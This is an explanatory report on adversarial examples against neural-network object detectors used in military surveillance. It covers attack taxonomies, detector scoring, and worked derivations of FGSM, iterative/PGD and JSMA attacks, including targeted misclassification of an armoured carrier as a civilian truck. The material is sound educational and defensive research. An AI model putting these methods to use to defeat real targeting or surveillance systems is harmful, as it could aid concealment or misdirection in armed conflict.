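# Adversarial examples against neural networks in military situational awareness: integrity and availability attacks

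## What is being attacked, and what counts as an attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model err. These models are mostly neural networks, programs that learn their numerical settings from labelled examples (thousands of photographs with the trucks marked, say) instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use them to find and label vehicles, ships, aircraft and people in more sensor data than their analysts could look through. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, reports that computer vision had already identified people and objects of interest in operations in Iraq and Syria. The essay adds that this use differs from most civilian uses because commanders most want machines in the places that are most dangerous for soldiers, where the opponent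 also has the most control over what a sensor will record.

### One vehicle, from sensor to decision

Suppose a surveillance drone flies over an armoured personnel carrier at the edge of a wood. The drone's camera turns each frame into a grid of numbers, the pixel values. An infrared camera would produce a different grid, as would synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes day or night and through cloud. The later steps are much the same for all three.

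The numbers go to an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. A classifier has a simpler job, returning one label for a whole image or for an already cropped part of it. Military engineers call these tasks automatic target detection and recognition. The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards every box below a preset threshold. Although the score looks like a probability, it is often not a reliable one.

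A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a few seconds of video yield one object with a position, a course and a speed. Many trackers are conventional statistical filters and contain no neural network. They usually keep an object through a few frames without a box, so fooling the detector in a single frame gains an attacker very little. Sensor fusion software then combines the track with radar contacts, intercepted signals or a patrol's report into one picture. The carrier appears as a symbol on a digital map, and a person decides from the map whether to watch it, avoid it or fire on it.

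Neural networks are used mainly for detection, though armed forces also use learned models at later steps. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a Swedish Defence Research Agency paper by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues, describes maritime surveillance software that learns normal ship movement and passes only deviations to operators, since no crew could check every ship. Operators can dismiss a false alarm, but nothing prompts them to question a ship that the software wrongly passes as normal.

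### Situational awareness and where the error enters

The person at the end of this chain needs situational awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Perception is knowing what is in the environment, such as an armoured carrier at the edge of the wood. Comprehension is understanding what that means, for instance that the carrier belongs to a reconnaissance unit and the opponent is probing the flank. Projection is predicting what will happen next, perhaps a river crossing tonight.

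Tomsett and colleagues (2018), some of them from the US Army Research Laboratory, used Endsley's model to think about adversarial examples. They argued that an error at the level of perception corrupts comprehension and projection, because both depend on the perceived elements. If the detector labels the carrier a civilian truck, an analyst can reason correctly and still leave the flank open.

This claim about dependence is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often an error actually gets through, which a commander would want to know. An error may be caught because a radar contact contradicts the label, or because the analyst knows that no civilian truck has used that road for a month. An error can also start at comprehension rather than perception. Models of normal ship traffic work on tracks, so a captain could, in principle, pass as harmless by keeping to the usual lane and speed, even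 with every position recorded correctly.

### How to score a detector

A false negative is an object that the detector missed, and a false positive is a box with no such object in it. If ten vehicles are in view and the detector returns twelve boxes above its threshold, eight of them correct, it has made two false negatives and four false positives. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it found, is 8/10 or 0.8. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 8/12 or about 0.67. A higher threshold would remove some of the false boxes but would probably also remove one or two correct ones.

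Researchers summarize the trade-off between precision and recall in one number, mean average precision (mAP). For each class of object, they sort the predicted boxes from most to least confident, add them one at a time, and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though many authors report it as a percentage.

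The score also depends on how closely a detector's box must match the human annotator's box. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For mAP@0.5, a ratio of 0.5 is enough. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the score over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it gives lower scores to detectors whose boxes fit loosely.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested well-known public detectors on military scenes with no attack present. The detectors had been trained on civilian pictures. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos shot in France and Norway, which no public model could have trained on. The vehicles included tanks, tracked howitzers and personnel carriers, some of them partly behind trees. The best detector scored 29.3% at the lenient 0.5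 setting. On small objects seen from the air (under 32 by 32 pixels), none scored above 10% on the stricter measure.

Extra training on civilian drone footage improved detection in aerial views but worsened it in views from the ground. One version of RT-DETR, among the strongest detectors in the comparison, rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial frames and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground frames. All the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one, so differences between the sites may explain some of the gap between the two views. The team concluded that training on military data remains necessary. Detectors in service presumably have such training and score better, but armed forces do not publish the scores.

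An attack's effect can only be judged against the same model's score on unaltered images, since a network may already miss most small vehicles from the air. A fall in mAP can also occur when the model still detects the vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues traced some of their low scores to models that found the tank but left its gun barrel out of the box, while the annotators had included it. A count of vehicles missed at a fixed threshold is often closer to what a commander cares about. The team had also merged tanks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle", and noted that a human operator would still have to judge the threat.

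### What makes an input adversarial

The perturbation is the change an attacker adds to an input. In most experiments, the researcher limits its size in advance to a budget, written ε. When ε is small, a human does not notice the change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), described in the next section, uses that budget in a single calculated step.

An adversarial example does not have to be computed. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines one as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which fraudsters had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, without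 optimisation. By this definition, mud smeared on a vehicle to defeat a detector is also an adversarial example, and it differs from ordinary camouflage only in its aim. Most research deals with computed examples, and it would be a mistake to apply its findings to mud, or findings about mud to computed examples.

Tomsett and colleagues classify attacks by influence, specificity and security violation, three axes they borrowed from *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Huang, Joseph and colleagues.

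Influence concerns when the attacker acts. A causative attack interferes with training, for example by adding mislabelled pictures to the training data, which is usually called poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves the trained model unchanged and acts through its inputs. Adversarial examples are exploratory attacks, and poisoning appears below only where the definitions require it.

Specificity describes how narrow the attacker's goal is. Huang and colleagues call an attack targeted when it aims at particular inputs, such as one specific carrier, and indiscriminate when errors on any of a broad class of inputs will do. Work on adversarial examples since then mostly uses the term as Vassilev and colleagues do, calling an evasion attack targeted when the attacker also chooses the wrong answer ("civilian truck") and untargeted when any wrong answer will do. This distinction matters in practice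 because making the network classify a carrier as a tank does not help hide it.

Attacks also differ in how the perturbation gets into the system, which the three axes do not cover. In digital delivery, the attacker changes the data after the sensor has recorded it. Most laboratory experiments work this way, and they assume an opponent who already has access to the data link or the computer. Such an opponent could also delete the frame, but the threat is still worth taking seriously because a slight alteration may avoid the suspicion that a missing frame raises. In physical delivery, the attacker changes the scene that the sensor records, so the pattern has to survive changes in distance, angle and light as well as the limits of the camera. Svenmarck and colleagues mention that a camouflage pattern on the ground might deceive the detectors of passing drones. Such an attack needs no access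 to a computer, but it is much harder to get right.

### Integrity and availability

The security-violation axis classifies attacks by what they break, using terms from computer security. Huang and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that causes false negatives, so that something hostile passes as harmless. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes unusable. A privacy violation, the third kind, extracts information from the model. It matters here only as preparation, because an opponent who can copy a detector can practise attacks on the copy.

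These definitions suit spam filters, where the attacker is always trying to get something through, but they fit a battlefield less well. Alhajjar describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that misidentifies friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. That is a false positive, and it may be what the opponent wanted, yet the system is still usable. The definitions should cover such cases.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that match the adversary's, regardless of the direction of the error. It defines an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's ability to get timely and reliable access to a system's outputs or functions. This category covers two quite different attacks, one on reliability and one on timeliness. Poisoning can degrade a model on all inputs until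 it is useless, while energy-latency attacks use inputs that increase computing time and power use, though the answers may stay correct.

The literature therefore uses "availability" for both a general loss of accuracy and a loss of speed or service. "Integrity" is also ambiguous. In conference slides, Vassilev summarizes an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, which also describes poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy. The two schemes classify some attacks differently.

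| Case | Huang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses one carrier and otherwise works normally | Integrity | Integrity |
| The detector labels a friendly vehicle as an enemy one | Poor fit: a false positive, with the system still usable | Integrity |
| Poisoned training data lower accuracy on everything | Availability | Availability |
| A pattern in the scene fills the map with false vehicles | Availability | Unclear: integrity by method, availability by effect |
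| An input multiplies the computing time for each frame | Poor fit: the answers may all be right | Availability |

In military use, the crowded map is difficult to classify. NIST's taxonomy places evasion, its name for attacks with adversarial examples, under integrity alone. For predictive models such as object detectors, which it treats separately from generative models such as chatbots, the only availability attack it lists against a system already in service is energy-latency, which slows the system or raises its energy use. But an operator facing three hundred false tanks has lost the use of the display, even if the computer is running at normal speed.

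In the rest of this report, an integrity attack makes a system's outputs wrong while the system appears to work. An availability attack, or denial of service, makes a system too slow, too cluttered or too unreliable to use. A drop in accuracy that users do not notice is therefore a matter of integrity, even where the researchers who measured it wrote "availability". The distinction depends partly on what users know. For example, an attack that makes a detector miss vehicles is an integrity attack at first, but becomes an availability attack once the crew finds out and switches the detector off.

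## How does the fast gradient sign method fool a network?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to fool deep neural networks with changes that people could hardly see, and coined the term "adversarial example". They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and ran an optimisation algorithm to find the smallest change that would make the network return that label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a row of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

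The search was slow because it recalculated the change many times for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Stronger attacks now exist, but most of them repeat the FGSM step, which is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### From the loss to the formula

Training uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network is on a given input. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns the correct label "vehicle" a probability of 82%, the loss is 0.20. At 38% it is 0.97, and at 100% it is 0. Researchers write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights (the numbers that training sets), x is the input and y is the correct label.

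During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker runs the same algorithm but holds the weights fixed and asks about the pixels. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇x J(θ, x, y), a list with one number per pixel. A value of +0.3 means that brightening this pixel by a tiny amount raises the loss by 0.3 times that amount. FGSM turns the list into an altered image, x':

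x' = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so +0.3 and +0.0001 both become +1, and −0.3 becomes −1. Multiplying the result by ε and adding it to x produces the new image, in which every pixel with a non-zero gradient has moved by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. It also requires the network's weights, which makes FGSM a white-box attack unless the attacker computes the image on a substitute model. The same formula applies to a detector, with J replaced by a loss that covers both boxes and labels.

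FGSM discards the sizes of the gradient values because it limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an L∞ limit of ε, every pixel may change by up to ε. Changing a pixel with a tiny gradient still adds a little to the loss, so the attacker changes it by the full ε too. If the limit applied instead to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the best single step would be proportional to the gradient, with most of the change going to the most sensitive pixels.

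Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ limit by the precision of digital images. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour channel and loses any finer difference, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than one level. In one demonstration, they used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step such a file can record, to change the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave to a photograph. The limit suits attacks that alter the data after the sensor, but it fits a pattern painted on a vehicle poorly, since paint changes a few pixels by a lot.

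Papers state ε on different scales. A budget of 8 brightness levels is 8 if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 8/255, or about 0.03, if they run from 0 to 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear scorer, the simplest possible model, decides whether a picture of 10,000 pixels shows a vehicle. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products and a constant. The total is the logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of an armoured carrier scores +1.5. The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−score), gives 82% confidence in "vehicle".

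The attacker sets ε = 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so the formula darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 changes push in the same direction, so together they lower it by 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2.0. The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, and confidence in "vehicle" drops to 38%. Any ε above 0.015 would have brought the score below zero.

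If each pixel changes by the same 0.02 but a coin toss decides whether it gets brighter or darker, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift (the standard deviation of the sum) is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, so the score stays between about 1.4 and 1.6 in practically every case. For the typical random shift to reach 1.5, ε would have to be 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white.

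With the weights and the original score held fixed, the number of pixels changes the result as follows:

| Pixels | Shift from FGSM | Typical shift from random signs | Confidence in "vehicle" after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 81% |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 38% |
| 40,000 | 8.0 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general result that the score shifts by ε·m·n for a picture with n pixels and an average weight of size m. The table slightly overstates the danger, because in a larger picture the ordinary evidence for "vehicle" also adds up over more pixels, and training may settle on smaller weights. Neither point affects the ratio between the effects of calculated and random changes, which grows with the square root of the number of pixels and is 100 in the example.

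Experiments on real models show the same gap between calculated changes and random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added a calculated perturbation, typically about 0.06 per pixel, to images of handwritten digits, and the attacked network misclassified all of them. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read, yet accuracy remained at 51%. A detector that copes with a grainy night camera may therefore still fail against a calculated change, and testing it with noise is a poor way to measure its resistance to attack. Training with noise does not help much either. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random ±ε noise to the training pictures, the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, against 89.4% for a network trained without noise. The network trained without noise was also 97.6% confident, on average, in its wrong answers, so discarding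 low-confidence outputs would have caught few of them.

### Are networks too linear?

A deep network is not a linear scorer, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool it because it behaves almost like one. Engineers build networks largely from linear parts, because these are easier to train. A common unit passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative values into zero. If a network behaves almost linearly around a given picture, the sum in the worked example applies to it too. In 2013, most researchers would have expected the network's complexity to be the cause, and Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever find.

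The evidence for this account was fairly good for its time. FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss, and it worked on many kinds of network. As ε increased along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples occupied only small pockets. The account also offered an explanation for transfer, in which an example fools a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it. If different networks all resemble the linear model fitted to the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases.

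*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. A network built from units of this kind divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper counted the regions that a straight line from an image passes through. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than lines in random directions, and the paper concluded that the linear explanation was false. That seems right if the explanation requires the original and altered images to lie in the same region. The result is weaker evidence against the looser claim that many small pixel changes add up to a large effect, because the network's error can keep rising along the line even as its slope changes. But if the slope keeps changing, a gradient measured only at the original image is a poor guide to the best altered image, and attackers can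 do better by measuring it again along the way.

### Repeating the step, and choosing the wrong answer

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes a small FGSM step, recalculates the gradient at the new image, takes another step, and clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took ten steps when ε was 8 levels. If brightening a pixel helps the attack for the first three steps and then starts to hurt it, BIM can reverse the change, whereas FGSM has already moved the pixel by the full ε.

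Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed these methods in one framework. The attacker looks for the image with the highest loss within the budget. FGSM is a one-step attempt at this. The multi-step version is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation technique, applied to the negative of the loss. After each step, PGD projects any image outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one, which for an L∞ budget is the same clipping as in BIM. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so that the attack does not depend on the gradient at the original image, which may be unhelpful.

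Each of these attacks has a targeted version, which needs only a different label and a change of sign:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y_target))

Here y_target is the answer that the attacker wants, and subtracting the step lowers the loss for that answer. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) explains why this matters when a model has many similar classes. An untargeted attack may produce a trivial error, such as one breed of dog for another. The paper therefore took the class that the network considered least likely as its target, which leads to errors like calling a dog an airplane. Repeated small steps towards the least likely class made an ImageNet classifier err on more than 99% of images, as Kurakin and colleagues reported. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.)

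### Why FGSM alone is a weak test

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a classifier on one-step adversarial examples, a form of adversarial training, and then attacked it in two ways. Both attacks targeted the least likely class. The budgets are in brightness levels, and the percentages are the shares of images the model still classified correctly.

| Training (accuracy on unaltered images) | One step, ε = 8 | One step, ε = 16 | Iterated, ε = 8 | Iterated, ε = 16 |
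|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (78.4%) | 27.2% | 29.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| On one-step examples (77.6%) | 74.5% | 73.9% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Testing with the one-step attack alone would make the second model look almost immune, but the iterated attack with the same budget reduces its accuracy to almost zero. The untargeted iterated attack was weaker in this experiment, but it still cut the model's accuracy to 23.5% at ε = 8. In the first row, doubling the budget did not strengthen the one-step attack. This is what one would expect if the loss stops rising linearly well before the end of the step.

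*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, attributes the false security mainly to gradient masking. Training on one-step examples can leave a network whose gradient at the original image points in a useless direction. An attack that measures the gradient only once then misses small changes that would still fool the network.

Kurakin and colleagues found a second flaw, which they called label leaking. Networks they had trained on FGSM examples scored higher on FGSM examples than on unaltered pictures. The formula uses the correct label y, and its single step alters the image so regularly that a network can learn to infer the label from the alteration. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM. The accuracy that remains after any single attack, including FGSM, is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a competent attacker, which may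 be far lower.

Later comparisons also found FGSM weaker than other attacks. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Podder and Ghosh attacked small networks trained on handwritten digits, reducing accuracy to 10% with FGSM, 2% with BIM and 1.35% with PGD. The FGSM and BIM images were about equally distorted, so those two results can be compared fairly. The PGD images were much more distorted, so the lower accuracy is weak evidence that PGD is a stronger method. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) tested nine attacks on a harder goal, making a model report several extra labels at once, and FGSM was the weakest.

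Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that examples from one-step attacks transferred between models somewhat better than those from iterated attacks. A model that withstands PGD on its own weights therefore still needs testing against examples computed on other models.

### Real but fragile features

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but it explains less well why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns are real evidence of an input's class. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even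 when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The researchers took each training picture, say a dog, perturbed it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". To a person, nearly every new label looks wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs. If the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10%, the level of guessing. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. When the wrong label followed a fixed rule for each class,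 so that the visible content of the pictures was misleading, it still scored 43.7%. The same training on the original pictures gives 95.3%. The new network had evidently learned to recognise real cats from changes that no person would associate with a cat.

Ilyas and colleagues also explained transfer this way, arguing that networks trained on similar data will find the same fragile features. When they trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most were also the most easily fooled by examples computed on the original network. They also built a training set containing mainly robust features and obtained fairly robust networks from ordinary training, but this result has held up less well. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the network kept 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255 but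 only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

Other researchers have questioned how real the fragile features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built training pictures containing mainly fragile features and trained networks on them with four methods, three of which learn without labels. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieves on ordinary pictures. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, fragile features scored 0.307 and robust ones 0.791. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are closer to shortcuts, useful mainly to networks that learn from labels. This is a reasonable correction to the theory, but it does little to reassure users of military detectors, which generally do learn from labels. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not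 So Weird*, proposed that many of these features come from small parts of things that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose.

A stronger objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately built perturbations that fooled one network but not similar ones. Networks trained on images perturbed this way learn almost nothing, and in a replication by Crawford and colleagues they scored 11.3% and 7.8%. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial examples could have causes other than the one they proposed.

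Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and showed them each successful adversarial example. If the copies also changed their answer, the example probably used a feature of the data. If their answers barely changed, it exploited a blind spot of one network, which the paper calls a bug. On CIFAR-10, about 64% of the successful examples were bugs at ε = 1/255, and about 40% at 3/255. At 8/255, a common budget in research, the figure was 0.2%, so PGD mostly finds fragile features at the usual budgets. The percentages depend on a threshold that the team chose, and there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, but the drop is steep enough that it would still appear with a different threshold.

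Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest a mechanism inside the network. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if it gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal inputs because only a few features are active. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference with one chosen feature adds up, much like the pixels in the worked example. In toy models, more superposition made networks easier to attack, and training networks against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that layers commonly have to represent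 more features than they have units. A standard ImageNet classifier, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two ideas by proposing that training against attacks makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research, which is fair. The strict linear explanation has failed its direct test, and fragile features have the best experimental support as the source of most adversarial examples at ordinary perturbation sizes.

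Removing a network's bugs does not necessarily make its fragile features harder to disturb. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. It removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to disturb the fragile features was 0.013 per pixel, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

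## How does the Jacobian saliency map attack fool a network?

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels a lot, whereas FGSM changes every pixel a little. The attacker chooses in advance which wrong answer the network should give. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). One of them, Ananthram Swami, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, although the paper tested the attack only on handwritten digits. They expected an attack that alters few inputs to be especially useful on data such as program files, which are harder to alter than pictures. Like FGSM, JSMA is a white-box attack, though the attacker does not need the training data.

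### A table of responses

For each pixel, a JSMA attacker calculates how much the score of each class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, rather than calculating the gradient of the loss. The results form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per input value and one column per class. For a 784-pixel picture and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries.

Papernot and colleagues showed why such a table is useful with a tiny two-input, one-output network. They trained it on the logical AND function, so the output should be 1 only when both inputs round to 1. The network returned 0.11 for the inputs (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input peaks sharply between these two points and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker can therefore use the Jacobian to find which inputs are worth changing.

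### The saliency rule

The attacker wants the target class t to gain and all the other classes to lose. A saliency map gives every input value i a score for how well it serves both aims. If Z_j is the logit of class j, the score is:

S(x, t)[i] = 0, if ∂Z_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂Z_j/∂x_i > 0

S(x, t)[i] = (∂Z_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂Z_j/∂x_i|, otherwise

An input feature scores zero if raising it lowers the target class's output or raises the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise, its score is the derivative of the target class's output multiplied by the absolute value of the sum of the other classes' derivatives.

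Suppose a classifier takes only four input values, which are all currently 0 and can be raised to at most 1. Its logits are 2.5 for "carrier", 0.5 for "tank" and 1.0 for "civilian truck", and the attacker wants it to output "civilian truck".

| Input | Carrier | Tank | Truck (target) | Sum of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
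| 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

Input 1 has the highest score, so the attacker raises it from 0 to 1. If the derivatives stay constant over the whole change, "truck" rises to 1.4 and "carrier" falls to 1.9. "Carrier" is still higher, so the attacker calculates a new Jacobian for the altered input. Suppose input 4 now scores highest, with derivatives of +0.4 for "truck", −0.3 for "carrier" and 0 for "tank". Raising it to 1 brings "truck" to 1.8 and "carrier" to 1.6, so the attack stops.

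The rule rejects some useful inputs. Raising input 2 at the start would have narrowed the gap between "truck" and "carrier" by 0.7, compared with 0.4 for input 4. Input 2 scores zero only because raising it also raises the output for "tank", which had no chance of becoming the top class. A variant in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) reduces the influence of such classes by weighting each derivative by the current probability of its class. In the example, the probability is 74% for "carrier" and 10% for "tank", so the weighted sum for input 2 becomes negative and the input is eligible.

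Papernot and colleagues calculated the derivatives from the logits, the outputs of the last layer before the probabilities, because the conversion to probabilities made the derivatives extreme and the saliency maps less accurate. Logits are also preferable because probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose in total. If the derivatives came from probabilities, the two quantities in the rule would be the same number with opposite signs, and the score would be the square of the target's derivative.

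### Pairs of pixels

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the published attack scores pairs of pixels, adding up their derivatives before applying the rule. In the paper's example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, so it fails because that sum is slightly above zero. Another has −0.5 and −6, and fails because its target derivative is negative. Their derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions and give the pair a score of about 26.6.

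Each round therefore has three steps: calculate the Jacobian, find the best pair, and change both pixels. The attack ends when the network returns the target label, the number of changed pixels reaches a preset limit, or no pixels are left to change. On the digits, the attack set each chosen pixel straight to full white and then removed it from the search. The attack never reverses a change, so a pixel that turns out to be useless still counts towards the total.

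Another version darkens pixels instead, with both inequalities reversed. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, distinguish four variants by whether the attacker raises or lowers pixel values and whether the derivatives come from logits or probabilities. Studies that report a result for "JSMA" without naming the variant are therefore hard to compare.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

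Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small network for reading digits, which they had trained on the 60,000 images of the MNIST collection. Each image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network read each one as each of the nine other digits, which made 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 of them.

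Brightening pixels succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. The successful examples changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second to compute. Darkening pixels worked much less well, with 64.7% success in 9,000 attempts. The team suggested that darkening removes information from the picture, making it harder for the network to recognise anything, including the target class.

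Success varied between pairs of digits. The digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, which makes sense for a method that can only add white to a picture. A defender therefore cannot judge from an average success rate how easily an attacker could turn one particular class into another, such as a carrier into a civilian truck. Papernot and colleagues proposed estimating this in advance from the share of pixels that score zero in the first saliency map. On the digits, that share followed the measured difficulty fairly closely.

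They also tested whether people could still read the altered digits, using 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants said whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Pictures shown | Participants | Read as the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| 222 unaltered digits | 74 | 95.3% |
| Altered digits with up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 184 across both altered groups, 1,707 pictures | 90% |
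| Altered digits with more pixels changed | (same group) | 71% |

The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but its test shows only that the digits stayed readable, because nobody asked the participants whether a picture looked tampered with. White specks on a black background are easy to see. The team also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was higher in every adversarial picture than in the unaltered ones, so a very simple program could have flagged them, at least in this collection. Isolated bright pixels might attract less attention in a noisy infrared frame, where they could pass for sensor faults.

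### How JSMA compares with FGSM

FGSM limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation and JSMA the L0 norm, which is the number of input values that differ from the original, however large each difference is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the L0 norm is ambiguous for colour images. JSMA counts the red, green and blue values separately, so changing all three in one pixel counts as three changes. Carlini and Wagner count it as one, because they see no realistic attacker who could alter only one colour.

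Whether JSMA or FGSM makes the smaller perturbation depends on the measure. On an image of a digit, FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes up to 784 pixels by 0.1 each, while a typical JSMA example changes 32 pixels by up to 1. The JSMA perturbation is smaller in L0, the number of pixels changed, but larger in L∞, the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm, which combines the number and size of the changes, is at most √32 ≈ 5.7 for JSMA and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 for FGSM.

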